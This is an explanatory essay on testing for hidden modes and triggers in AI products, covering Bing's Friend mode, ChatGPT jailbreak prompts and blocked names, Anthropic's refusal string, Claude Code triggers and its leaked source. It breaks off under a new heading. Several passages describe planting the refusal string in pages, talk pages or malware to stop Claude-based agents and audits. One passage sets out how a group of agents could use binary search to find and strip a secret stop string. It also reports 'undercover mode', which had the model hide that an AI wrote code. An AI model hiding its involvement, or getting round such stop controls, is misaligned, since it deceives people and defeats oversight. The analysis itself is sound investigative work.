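The tester borrows five accounts and opens 60 fresh sessions on each, because anything said earlier in a conversation can steer the model. On each account, the tester types "#mode friend" in 20 sessions, "#mode neighbour" in another 20, and no command in the rest. Neighbour mode is a control whose name the tester made up and checked appears nowhere on the web. The tester then sends the same message about a bad day at school in every session, and somebody who hasn't seen the commands judges whether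 the reply acts out a special mode. Finally, the tester keeps sending messages until the server ends the session.

These invented figures show what the results might look like, out of 100 sessions for each command:

| Command | Acts out a mode, if there is no switch | Passes the limit, if there is no switch | Acts out a mode, if Friend mode is real | Passes the limit, if Friend mode is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
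| "#mode friend" | 62 | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| "#mode neighbour" | 57 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| No command | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Even if there is no switch, a reporter who tries only "#mode friend" will see what looks like a Friend mode 62% of the time. The control, a mode that the tester made up, appears to work 57% of the time. With 100 sessions for each command, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance alone will often produce a gap of 5.

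If Friend mode is real, the gap grows to 39 points, far too large to be due to chance. That would still not quite prove that Microsoft had built the mode. "Friend" may simply be an easier part to play than "neighbour", or the model may have found press reports about Friend mode. The tester can address the first possibility by adding several more invented names, such as "coach" and "pen pal". Checking whether the mode lifts the message limit avoids both problems, because the model cannot lift the limit by playing a part.

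The test needs several accounts because a vendor may turn a feature on for only some users. If Friend mode is on for one of the five accounts, 20 of the 100 sessions will run past the limit, which looks like an unreliable command. Sorting the results by account shows that all 20 sessions on one account ran past the limit and none on the others did. If the chatbot were role-playing unreliably, the sessions past the limit would be spread roughly evenly across all five accounts.

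The figures also show how little an ordinary demonstration proves. Say the tester starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that Friend mode is real. A single session in which the chatbot acts like a friend has a probability of 96% if the mode is real and 62% if it isn't. The tester should then raise the estimate only slightly:

(0.20 × 0.96) / (0.20 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.62) ≈ 0.28

Passing the limit is much stronger evidence. The tester doesn't know in advance whether a real Friend mode would lift the limit, but might put the chance at 50%, and the chance that a server fault would lift it without such a mode at 1%. If the limit lifts after the tester enters "#mode friend", the estimated probability that the mode exists rises from 20% to about 93%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls only to about 11%, because Microsoft could have built a Friend mode and left the limit in place.

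A mode might have no effect outside the text, for example if Microsoft only placed a different system prompt before the user's message. In that case, the tester can compare the chatbot's descriptions of the mode across sessions and accounts, with web search off if possible. Liu and von Hagen got the same rules word for word because the model was copying them. Made-up descriptions tend to vary, as they did for Berry.

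The tester can also watch the network requests. If the client program handles "#mode friend", the request should change, as it did when users chose Creative or Precise. If a server-side rule handles it, the request may look the same as usual, and the tester has to look for a new label, tool or limit in the response. With some later products, such as Claude Code, people could skip much of this testing by searching the client program's code for the trigger.

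### ChatGPT's two Developer Modes

ChatGPT users had a similar confusion in 2023 over "Developer Mode". Prompts that circulated online told ChatGPT that it had a mode of this name in which its usual rules did not apply, and the model sometimes responded as if this were true. OpenAI had built no such mode, so these prompts were jailbreaks. The name was part of the prompt's fiction, and a different name could have worked too.

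People could easily mistake the story for a leak, because "Developer Mode" sounds like something a software company would have and ChatGPT could act as if it had just been unlocked. Trying an invented name would have exposed the problem here too. If asking for "Harbour Mode" had produced the same kind of answers, the reply to "Developer Mode" would have been no evidence that OpenAI had built such a mode.

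In September 2025 OpenAI gave the name Developer Mode to a real feature. It lets ChatGPT use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other programs. Some of these tools only look things up, while others can change data, such as a record in a company's database. OpenAI describes the setting in its documentation, so it is not a hidden mode.

A user can check that Developer Mode is on without asking ChatGPT. When it is on, the connected tools become available in the conversation, and the computer running a tool receives a request when ChatGPT uses it. If the setting is off and the user types that Developer Mode is now on, ChatGPT may still reply as though it were, but that computer will receive no request.

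## Strings that stopped ChatGPT and Claude, 2024 to 2026

Around December 1, 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot could not write the name "David Mayer". When asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT began to answer, then the text vanished and the message "I'm unable to produce a response" replaced it. Anyone could repeat this test without relying on the chatbot's description of itself. A language model can write a fake error message, but it can't delete text already on the user's screen.

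### ChatGPT's blocked names

Typing the name ended the chat even mid-conversation, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. Users tried other names and pooled their results. The forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* lists six that caused an error: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

The names that caused no error helped rule out some theories. The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cites work by Turley and Zittrain, both law professors, so 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit. ChatGPT handled them normally. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) pointed out that ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", although many people online suspected that the block protected David Mayer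 de Rothschild, of the banking family. Sewell (2024), in *Solved*, reported that adding a dot or a middle initial to a blocked name avoided the block.

This suggests that a few lines of ordinary code checked for a first name, a space and a surname. A model following an instruction in its system prompt would probably have avoided the name with a middle initial too. The block is also unlikely to have been in the model's weights. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the names failed only in the consumer ChatGPT apps and not in OpenAI's API.

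Some users in the forum thread suspected a glitch token, which is a token so rare in a model's training data that the model responds to it erratically. Others replied that glitch tokens had never produced this error message, that most models would split "David Mayer" into separate tokens, and that the name was far too common on the web to be missing from a model's training data.

The filter seems to have checked ChatGPT's output. 404 Media reported that the chat failed when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, a prompt that does not contain the name. In the forum thread, a user described asking about Akhmed Chatayev, a militant said to have used "David Mayer" as an alias. ChatGPT wrote "Chatayev" repeatedly but broke off when the user asked about aliases.

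OpenAI spokesman Metin Parlak would not discuss individual cases but said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy", according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). The company also said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that by December 3 ChatGPT could write that name again but still could not write the other five.

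Three of the five had obvious reasons to be on a block list. ChatGPT had falsely accused Hood, an Australian mayor, of bribery and Turley of sexual harassment. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to use European privacy law to make OpenAI delete personal data. But Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and nobody found a convincing reason for blocking Faber's name.

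Benj Edwards of Ars Technica wrote that OpenAI had created the filter in April 2023, after a settlement with Hood. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called this speculation. Edwards replied in the comments that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed the claim, which is rather weak support. Techdirt had better evidence for the date, since one of its readers had reported that ChatGPT broke on "Brian Hood" a year and a half earlier, about a month after Hood threatened to sue.

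The filter was a hidden mode because OpenAI built it and did not tell users that certain names would end their chats. OpenAI said the filter had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. ChatGPT could not explain the failure, and its suggestion to The Independent that the cause might be "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" was presumably a guess.

### Anthropic's refusal string

Anthropic's refusal string had the opposite history. The company published it for developers, and other people then found uses that it had not intended.

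When a developer's program streams a reply from Claude, Anthropic's server sends the text in small pieces as the model produces it. If a safety classifier stops the reply, the program may have received very little of it. In the example in Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the program receives only the text "Hello.." and the stop reason "refusal".

The developer's program has to check for the stop reason, deal with the half-finished reply on the screen and show its own message. It must also remove or change the turn that caused the refusal, or Claude will keep refusing. The developer still pays for the output generated before the stop. A program that handles other refusals well may mishandle this one, because those arrive either as ordinary text from the model or as an error code from the server before the model has written anything.

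The documentation gave developers a string that produced the refusal every time they sent it as a prompt. They could use it to test how their software handled a refusal, rather than writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules and hoping that the classifier reacted. The string consisted of the words "Anthropic magic string trigger refusal" in capitals, joined by underscores, followed by 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F). There are about 10^77 ways to choose those digits, so nobody would type the string by accident.

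Anthropic did not explain which part of its system responded to the string. A server-side rule seems most likely, since the string worked every time. Rules on Anthropic's servers also changed some customers' bills in the spring of 2026.

### How a test became an off switch

The string also worked inside a longer text. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could put it: a form that customers fill in, a document or wiki page that a program retrieves for Claude, an error log that a tool returns, or a group chat. All of this text ends up in the model's input, and the rule evidently applied whether the string came from a developer's test or a stranger's document.

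Suppose the toy shop's assistant runs on Claude, and a customer pastes the string into a complaint about a broken train. The shop's program sends the complaint to Anthropic and gets a refusal. The customer then writes "Hello?" The program sends the whole conversation again, including the string, and gets another refusal. This continues until the program deletes the complaint or starts a new conversation. If another program later asks Claude to summarise the day's complaints in a single request, this customer's message blocks the whole summary.

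Frichette calls this a risk in how developers connect Claude to untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude. That is partly fair, because Anthropic had told developers to reset the conversation after a refusal. But in its 2025 documentation, Anthropic neither warned them that outsiders could plant the string nor suggested filtering it out.

The string could also help someone avoid an inspection. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated audit in which Claude reads a document or source code and decides which checks to run. If the document's footer contains the string, Claude stops before choosing any, and the audit ends without collecting evidence. The record may look like a normal completion unless the program treats a refusal as an error. Olejnik recommends marking such a document "assessment incomplete" and examining it without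 a language model.

A person could put the string in their own messages to use the same trick on a bot that enforces a website's rules. Frichette notes that the string could also reveal whether a service used Claude, because only Claude reacted to it.

### Blogs, Wikipedia and malware

In early 2026 some site owners used the string to keep Claude away. Aphyr, a blogger who was getting a lot of spam written by language models, added it to every page of the blog. When asked about one of these pages, Claude's app showed a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the chat. A reader wondered whether the string would also stop Claude from working on a code repository, and Aphyr thought it would.

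Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so Aphyr had to test the string at a new address each time. The string worked only inside an HTML "code" tag, which marks text as computer code, and did nothing in an ordinary paragraph or in the page's header. One possible reason is that Claude's web tool converted pages to a simpler format before the model read them. Such converters often put a backslash before each underscore in ordinary text but leave code alone. The added backslashes would have kept the string from matching exactly.

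A Wikipedia editor named Gurkubondinn also used the string against an AI agent called Tom, which ran on Claude and edited as TomWikiAssist. *The Interrogation* (clawtom, 2026), published on the agent's own blog, recounts that Gurkubondinn posted the string twice on the account's talk page. Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of Covexent, operated the agent. Tom had written articles on subjects such as Constitutional AI, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, and had no approval to run as a bot.

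*The Refusal String Attack*, a later post by clawtom, describes the effect. Tom's scheduled program regularly fetched the talk page, and its session stopped each time. The logs showed policy violations instead of errors, which suggested that Tom was doing something forbidden, so the first attempted fix was to remove its Wikipedia task. The sessions kept stopping, probably because Tom's stored context still contained the string from earlier runs. Finding the cause took twelve hours. Jacobs then cleared the context and added code that replaces the string before the model reads it.

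An AI agent's account of its own breakdown needs outside evidence, just as Bing Chat's descriptions of its modes did. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* says that the string worked, that the bot fell silent and that another editor then blocked it. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* says the attempt failed. According to the agent, the block came before the string. If so, Tom's silence on Wikipedia is weak evidence that the string worked, because a blocked account can't edit articles.

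Tom says it submitted a filter for the string to NanoClaw, the software it runs on. This repair is better evidence because other people can check whether the code exists. Gadget Review may have meant only that Tom recovered. Malwarebytes reported that Tom was soon posting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about ways to get around the string.

Malware authors also had a reason to use the string, since it could stop a Claude-based scanner before it classified the file. Frichette lists one real-world example but does not describe it. A related, better documented method does not need the string. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, describes a malicious JavaScript file that begins with a long comment about forbidden topics. The computer skips comments when it runs the program, but a language model that reads the file from the top may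 refuse to continue before it reaches the harmful code. Scanners that search for known patterns or watch what the program does still work.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* likewise reports on malware containing plainly visible text meant to frustrate AI analysis. Because this method uses ordinary language, Anthropic could not stop it by retiring a string. It is also less dependable because, as Olejnik points out, whether a model refuses such text depends on the vendor's policy and the context.

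### The second string and the patch

Anthropic also documented a string for testing "redacted thinking". Some Claude models reason at length before they reply, and Anthropic's safety systems sometimes encrypted part of that reasoning. The string was meant to produce encrypted reasoning on demand, so that developers could make sure their programs handled it. It had the same form as the refusal string, with "redacted thinking" in place of "refusal" and a different sequence of 64 digits.

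Olejnik describes both strings as dependable triggers. Frichette tried the second on several models and could not get it to work reliably. A developer who tested a program with it might therefore have believed the program could handle redacted thinking when the test had never produced any.

Anthropic patched the refusal string in May 2026, according to Frichette, so pages and documents that contain it no longer stop Claude. Site owners who used it to block Claude have lost that protection. Anthropic's current documentation does not mention the string or offer a replacement. Developers can still test how their programs handle refusals by having a mock server send a saved copy of one, though this does not confirm that Claude's real refusals look the same.

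Refusals now come with an explanation, which might have shortened Jacobs's twelve-hour search. The example in the documentation includes the category "cyber" and a sentence saying that the request could enable cyber harm. Anthropic also advises developers to send a refused request to a different Claude model, since the same one will usually refuse again.

However, a refusal still arrives as a successful response. If a developer sends Claude a large batch of requests, the results mark each refused request as "succeeded" and list the stop reason separately. An audit program that checks only for errors could make the mistake Olejnik described.

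### Comparison with the EICAR test file

Antivirus companies have used a harmless test string since the 1990s. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing a scanner with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. Researchers therefore agreed on a file of 68 printable characters that scanners would report as if it were a virus. The file is also a working DOS program that only prints a short message containing its own name.

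Tom's post compares the refusal string to this file. Both let people test a safety system without doing anything dangerous, and both depend on the vendor agreeing to react to something harmless. But the EICAR string's 68 characters must come at the start of the file, and only spaces, line breaks and similar characters may follow, up to a total of 128 characters. Abrams (1999), who is not the Abrams who tested Bing Chat, noted that most scanners ignored the string if anything came before it. A news article can therefore quote the EICAR string without setting off a scanner that follows this rule, but Anthropic's string stopped Claude even in the middle of a long web page.

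A scanner that finds the EICAR file usually quarantines it and continues with the other files, while Claude stopped the whole conversation.

The comparison is also imperfect, according to Clawtom, because people run the EICAR test on their own scanners, whereas someone else plants the refusal string. This difference matters less than the rule about position. A stranger can send somebody an EICAR file too, but the result is normally a false alarm about one file.

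Anthropic could have used a similar rule and reacted only when the string was the user's entire message. Developers could still have run the test as documented, but a copy of the string in a web page or an error log would have done nothing. A commenter on Aphyr's blog predicted a safer arrangement, in which developers would turn on the test in a part of the request that the model does not read. A web page cannot change that part of a request.

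### Stop strings as a safety measure

The refusal string also led to a proposal that AI companies give their models a secret stop string. During training, a model would learn to end its turn whenever the string appeared anywhere in its input. The company would then put the string in files that its AI agents should never open, such as those that contain passwords or control the agents' restrictions. An agent that opened one would stop immediately. The main advantage would be the same persistence that caused Tom so much trouble. The string would stay in the conversation, so a program that automatically tells idle agents to keep going could not restart the agent.

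For a model that runs on its vendor's servers, a server-side rule could stop it more cheaply and reliably than training could. Supporters of training want the stopping behavior in the weights because an agent might edit the software around it or copy itself to a computer without the rule. The vendor could also use both methods.

The main objection is that the string would leak. Malware authors could then put it in their programs, and others could use it to stop the model from reading things it was supposed to read. Supporters answer that Anthropic's string was public from the start, while a company could use this one only in its own systems and protect it like any other trade secret. The string should also look like an ordinary random identifier, because one that begins with "magic string" is easy to recognise.

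A group of agents might still find the string. Suppose a file has 1,024 lines and one of them contains it. The group gives half the lines to one agent. If that agent stops, the string is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. The group then splits the half with the string in the same way. After ten rounds it knows which line contains the string, and on average five agents have stopped. The others can then use an ordinary program to remove the string from everything they read. Using several different strings would slow the group down, but a company that had trained them into its model would have to retrain the model to replace them, whereas it could change a server-side rule in minutes.

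## Trigger words and unreleased features in Claude Code, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's refusal string worked on the company's servers, so outsiders could only guess at the code behind it. Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, reads and edits the files in a project when a user types a request at the command line. Outsiders can examine more of its code, because anyone who installs the client program can search it for trigger words.

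### Searching for "ultrathink"

In April 2025, Anthropic published a guide to Claude Code that recommended using the word "think" to make Claude reason longer before replying. The guide listed four phrases, "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink". Each was supposed to give Claude a larger thinking budget than the one before, meaning a higher limit on the number of tokens it could use for reasoning. Anthropic had already mentioned three of the four phrases in its release note for version 0.2.44, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026).

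In *Claude Code*, Willison investigated whether "ultrathink" was a feature of the model or of the program. Willison downloaded the program from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Anthropic had compressed the code, which shortens the names in it to a letter or two but has to preserve any text that the program compares with a user's message, or the comparison would fail. Willison restored the line breaks with a formatting tool, then searched for "ultrathink" and printed the 30 lines on either side of each match.

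The search turned up a chain of if-statements. Claude Code converted the message to lower case and looked for 14 phrases, starting with those that set the largest budget.

| Thinking tokens | Phrases in Anthropic's guide | Phrases found only in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 31,999 | "think harder", "ultrathink" | "think intensely", "think longer", "think really hard", "think super hard", "think very hard" |
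| 10,000 | "think hard" | "think about it", "think a lot", "think deeply", "think more", "megathink" |
| 4,000 | "think" | none |

The order of the checks mattered because "think harder" contains "think hard". If the program had looked for the middle group first, "think harder" would have set only 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic had announced the four phrases and their ranking, so "ultrathink" was a documented command and not a hidden mode. The token numbers and the other ten phrases came from the code. In the code, "think harder" and "ultrathink" set the same budget, so there were three levels instead of the four in the guide. "Megathink" narrowly qualifies as a hidden trigger, though users could get the same result by typing "think hard".

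In a few minutes, Willison's search mostly answered the kind of question that nobody could answer for Bing Chat's "#mode friend". A little doubt remained because Willison only presumed that 31,999 was a thinking budget, and the model might also have reasoned longer on reading the word "ultrathink", whatever the program did. Decode Claude's *UltraThink is Dead. Long Live Extended Thinking* supports the presumption with a simplified version of the code from January 2026, which passes the number to Anthropic's API as the thinking budget. The API requires this budget to be smaller than the total output allowed, which probably explains why the number is one short of 32,000.

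### Setting the budget by accident

If a programmer types "I think clearer variable names would help", Claude Code lets the model use up to 4,000 tokens for reasoning because the message contains "think". Changing "clearer" to "longer" creates the phrase "think longer", which raises the limit to 31,999 tokens, the same as for "ultrathink".

The program matched strings of letters regardless of word boundaries. "Let's think about iterating over the rows" set a thinking budget of 10,000 tokens because "iterating" starts with "it", which completes "think about it". "Don't overthink this" set a budget of 4,000, although the user was asking for less thinking. In Decode Claude's simplified code, a message with no trigger got no thinking budget.

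These accidents probably did little harm, because the budget was a ceiling and the model could stop well short of it. Still, a user might have waited longer for some replies than for others without knowing why. Announcing the four phrases did not prevent this, because the passage Willison quotes did not explain how loosely the program matched them. In June 2025 Anthropic added triggers in languages other than English, but its release note did not list them.

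### Retirement and return

Anthropic gradually made the keyword "ultrathink" unnecessary. Version 2.0.0 let users turn extended thinking on and off with the Tab key, according to ClaudeLog. On January 16, 2026, Anthropic's Sarah Deaton closed a discussion of the keyword, commenting that it was "now deprecated and thinking mode is enabled by default". Decode Claude found that the default budget was 31,999 tokens, so everyone using a supported model already had what the keyword used to provide. When people typed the word, Claude Code displayed a notice that the keyword no longer did anything.

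"Ultrathink" came back within two months with a different function. By then Claude Code had an "effort" setting. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that this setting affects not only reasoning but also how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work, and how far it gets before consulting the user. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and posts as bcherny, told users that "ultrathink" would give them high effort for a single turn.

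Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists the return of "ultrathink" among the changes it made after users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. However, the release note reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* announces the keyword's return together with the lower default effort level, so Anthropic may have expected some of the complaints. Most users kept the medium default, and Anthropic changed it back to high on April 7. If "ultrathink" still meant high effort then, it made no difference to anyone using the default.

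According to Anthropic's *Model configuration* page as of November 2026, when a prompt contains "ultrathink", Claude Code adds an instruction to the model's input to reason more deeply on that turn. Typing the word in the terminal can also raise the turn to "xhigh", the second-highest of five effort levels, but only with certain recent models, including Opus 5.5, which normally starts at medium.

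The word appears in rainbow colours when it can raise the effort, so users can see the trigger before they send the message. It does not raise the effort inside quotation marks or a file path, so people who are only writing about it don't trigger it by accident. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) also records a setting, added on October 31, that turns the keyword off.

Claude Code now treats "think", "think hard" and "think more" as ordinary text. The model may still act on them, since Anthropic's page also advises users who want more thinking to ask for it in the prompt. The answer to Willison's question has changed for these phrases, because they worked through the program in April 2025 and any effect they have now comes from the model.

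### The source code published by mistake

Willison had worked with compressed code. On March 31, 2026, people obtained the original source code because Anthropic had included a source map in version 2.1.88 of the npm package.

A source map links each piece of compressed code to the line it came from, so a developer can trace a crash to code with readable names and comments. *Inside Claude Code* compares it to a translation key. A source map can contain the original files or give their location. Kim (2026), in *The Claude Code Source Leak*, says the readable code was in the map itself, while Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the map pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's cloud storage.

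Anyone who followed the map could read about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, noticed the map and posted about it. By the time Anthropic withdrew the package, people had made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

AkitaOnRails (2026) rejected a theory that blamed the leak on a known bug in Bun, the software Anthropic used to build Claude Code, because that bug affected a different part of Bun. A simpler explanation is that somebody forgot to exclude source maps from the package or to turn them off in the build. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and confirmed that it had exposed no customer data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, points out that the company had made a similar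 mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

### Code that is missing, off or for employees

According to a widely reported count, the leaked code contained 44 feature flags. *Claude Code's Secret Features*, a site that analyses the code, counts 89 flags that take effect when Anthropic builds the program, over 500 more that Anthropic controls from its servers, and at least 291 checks for whether the user is an employee. The lower count may be based on a narrower definition of a feature.

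The three kinds of check differ in what reaches a customer's computer. In this simplified sketch, the conditions resemble those in the leaked code and the actions are invented:

```
if feature("KAIROS"):
    start_background_agent()

if server_flag("tengu_scratch"):
    open_shared_folder()

if user_type == "ant":
    show_internal_tools()
```

Before the program ships, Anthropic's build software replaces the first condition with "false" in the public version and deletes the next line because it can never run. Customers' copies therefore don't contain the background agent, and no phrase they type can start it.

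The second condition stays in the program. Claude Code fetches the flag's value from a server while it runs, so Anthropic can turn on the shared folder without publishing a new version. *Claude Code's Secret Features* states that these flags are off for everyone outside Anthropic. The leaked code can't show whether that is still true, because Anthropic can change the values on the server at any time.

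The third condition is true only for Anthropic's staff. The company sets the user type when it builds the program, so the public version also lacks this code. Someone using Willison's method on a public copy would find only the second kind. The leak was unusual because it exposed all three kinds.

The features behind the flags included Kairos, an assistant that would keep working in the background while the user was idle. A related function called autoDream would merge duplicates and remove contradictions in Claude's stored memories. Ultraplan would send demanding tasks to the cloud, and a character called Buddy would comment on the user's work. Another flag covered a "coordinator" that assigns jobs to several agents.

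Some reports described features as secret when they were already public. *Inside Claude Code* lists a voice interface, but Anthropic had been publishing fixes for its voice mode since at least early March. Axios notes that remote control from a phone had also been released. Ultraplan was unreleased at the time, but it was in Anthropic's release notes by April 10.

### Undercover mode

The most disputed discovery was "undercover mode". When someone used Claude Code to contribute to a public software project, this mode instructed the model to leave out Anthropic's internal codenames, the phrase "Claude Code", any mention of being an AI, and the line that normally credits Claude as a co-author. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the result would look as though a human had written all of it.

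Alex Kim, the developer whose analysis the magazine drew on, called the mode "a one-way door" because a user could force it on but not off. Kim considered it reasonable to hide codenames but wrote that "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing."

Customers probably never had a working undercover mode, though Scientific American's account could suggest that every copy of Claude Code included one. AkitaOnRails ties the mode to employee accounts, and Vazquez-Elsayed (2026), in *Claude Code Source Leak*, found that the public version reduces the mode's functions to trivial return values. Anthropic built the mode on purpose and kept it quiet, but the people left uninformed were mostly maintainers of public projects, not Claude Code's users. Those maintainers might have accepted code from an Anthropic employee without knowing that Claude had written it.

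Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. Its statements to Axios and Nolan addressed the leak but did not defend or explain the mode. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode let Anthropic test unannounced models, or work with unannounced partners, without revealing them. That would explain the rule about codenames, but not why an employee's contribution had to hide the name of a product that anyone could buy.

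In Anthropic's defence, customers can also remove the co-author line with a documented setting, so maintainers already couldn't assume that a person wrote any code without one. But a customer who changes that setting is making a choice about their own work, whereas undercover mode gave the model a standing instruction to hide its involvement.

### Ordinary flags and reasonable complaints

Most of the unreleased features look like normal engineering, the kind of switched-off code that Hodgson described. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios about features that seemed complete but had not shipped. Several of the supposed secrets appeared in the next month's release notes. The company also announces some gradual releases, including one in April for a tool that runs Windows commands. Code that is switched off or missing from the public version doesn't affect customers, so it isn't a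 hidden mode.

This defence does not cover code that was running. Claude Code appeared to search prompts for swear words, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", then log that the user had expressed negativity. Kim told Scientific American that the log measured whether users were getting more frustrated from one release to the next, and that it did not change the model's replies. If so, nobody could have discovered it by comparing replies, only by reading the code or inspecting what the program sent to Anthropic. The 2025 code for "ultrathink" seems to have kept a similar record, since each of its branches passed the token count to a function under the label "tengu_thinking".

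Counting swear words to measure how well a product is working is fairly harmless. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more concerned that a company could collect the information for one purpose and later use it for another. The code on a user's computer can't show how the company later uses the information.

Kim and Vazquez-Elsayed also highlighted "fake tools". One flag apparently signaled Anthropic's server to add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. A competitor that trained its own model on recorded traffic would then teach it to use tools that didn't exist. Anthropic's reason for wanting this was understandable, but paying customers' requests would have carried the decoys without their knowledge.

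Flags can also make ordinary faults harder to find. In March 2026 a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions, so that it seemed forgetful. Customers reported the problem, but Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce it on their own copies and took more than a week to confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic then promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

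Since November 6, users have been able to stop Claude Code from fetching flags without turning off its usage reporting. Every flag then takes the default value built into the program. A user who suspects that a flag has changed something can run the same task several times with fetching on and several times with it off, then compare the results. The test won't identify which flag was responsible or detect anything that is on by default.

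The program has become harder to read. On April 17, less than three weeks after the leak, Anthropic replaced the JavaScript in the npm package with a native binary, a file of machine instructions. Anthropic gave no reason in its release note, and the change may have been unrelated to the leak. A search for a known word may still find it in a binary, but working out what the program does with that word takes more skill than reformatting JavaScript. Even the client's complete source code would not have exposed rules on Anthropic's servers, such as the HERMES.md rule that changed some customers' bills that spring.

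## Unannounced server rules that changed bills and answers, April to June 2026

On April 25, 2026, a Claude Code customer who posts on GitHub as sasha-id filed issue 53262 about $200.98 in charges from Anthropic for "extra usage", the pay-as-you-go rate for customers who exceed their subscription's allowance. But the dashboard for sasha-id's Max 20x plan showed that 86% of the week's allowance was left. The charges were triggered by a file name, HERMES.md, in the project's history.

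### Paying extra for a file name

Programmers who use Git, the most common system for tracking changes to code, save their work in commits and describe each one in a short message. Claude Code sends recent commit messages with each request to give the model context about recent work on the project. If one of those messages contained "HERMES.md", Anthropic's server charged the request to extra usage instead of the subscription's allowance.

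The test needed only a small new project and two commands:

```
git commit -m "add HERMES.md"
claude -p "say hello"
```

The second command sends Claude one prompt and then exits. It returned the error "You're out of extra usage" instead of a greeting. This made testing easy, because each request from an account with no extra usage left either clearly succeeds or clearly fails, and failed requests cost nothing. A customer with credit left would have received a normal greeting and been billed slightly more.

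| What the project contained | Where the request was charged |
|---|---|
| Commit message "add HERMES.md" | Extra usage |
| Commit message "add hermes.md" | Subscription |
| Commit message "add HERMES.txt" | Subscription |
| Commit message "add AGENTS.md" | Subscription |
| A file named HERMES.md that no commit message mentioned | Subscription |

Bing Chat could role-play a Friend mode that may never have existed, but a model can't charge a customer's account by role-playing. Anyone who typed the same lines also got the same results, at least until Anthropic changed the rule.

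### Halving the suspect text

sasha-id used binary search (repeated halving) to find the string. A group of agents could find a secret stop string the same way.

Suppose a project has 64 commit messages and one of them causes the charge. The tester copies 32 of them into a new project, joining them into one long commit message because Claude Code sends only recent ones, and then asks Claude to say hello. If the request is billed as extra usage, the trigger is among those 32; otherwise, it is among the other 32. Each further test halves the number of remaining messages, so six tests are enough to find the trigger. Trying the messages one by one could take 63.

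The tester can then search the message that contains the trigger in the same way. If the message has eight words, three more tests identify the word that contains the trigger. If the tester then split "HERMES.md" into "HERMES" and ".md", both halves would be billed to the subscription, which would show that the trigger spans the split.

The method assumes that one piece of text is responsible and that it works every time. If the server reacted only when two commit messages appeared together, the tester could separate them in the first round and find nothing in either half. An unreliable trigger can also make the tester discard the wrong half. If the trigger works 90% of the time, like the one in *AGENTQ*, this happens in 5% of rounds, because the tested half contains the trigger 50% of the time and the trigger then fails 10% of the time. The chance of getting through six rounds without a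 mistake is 0.95^6, or about 74%. Running each test three times and counting even one charge as a hit raises that chance to 99.7%.

Some conditions aren't in the prompt's text. According to Anthropic, as quoted by Willison (2026), the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in March 2026 affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A tester could not have found that condition by repeatedly halving the prompts.

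Binary search finds where the trigger is, but the tester still has to work out which property of the text matters. The best evidence is a pair of inputs that differ in one detail and give different results, in this case "add HERMES.md" and "add hermes.md". The two messages mean the same thing, so a classifier that judged a request's topic would probably have treated them alike, while a rule that compares strings exactly would treat them differently.

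The other rows of the table rule out other explanations. The HERMES.txt row shows that the capitalised name alone was not enough, and the AGENTS.md row shows that the server did not react to every file of this type. The last row shows that the file itself was not the cause. A careful tester would also run the pair of tests several times in both orders, in case the account had reached a limit between the first test and the second.

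### What the rule was looking for

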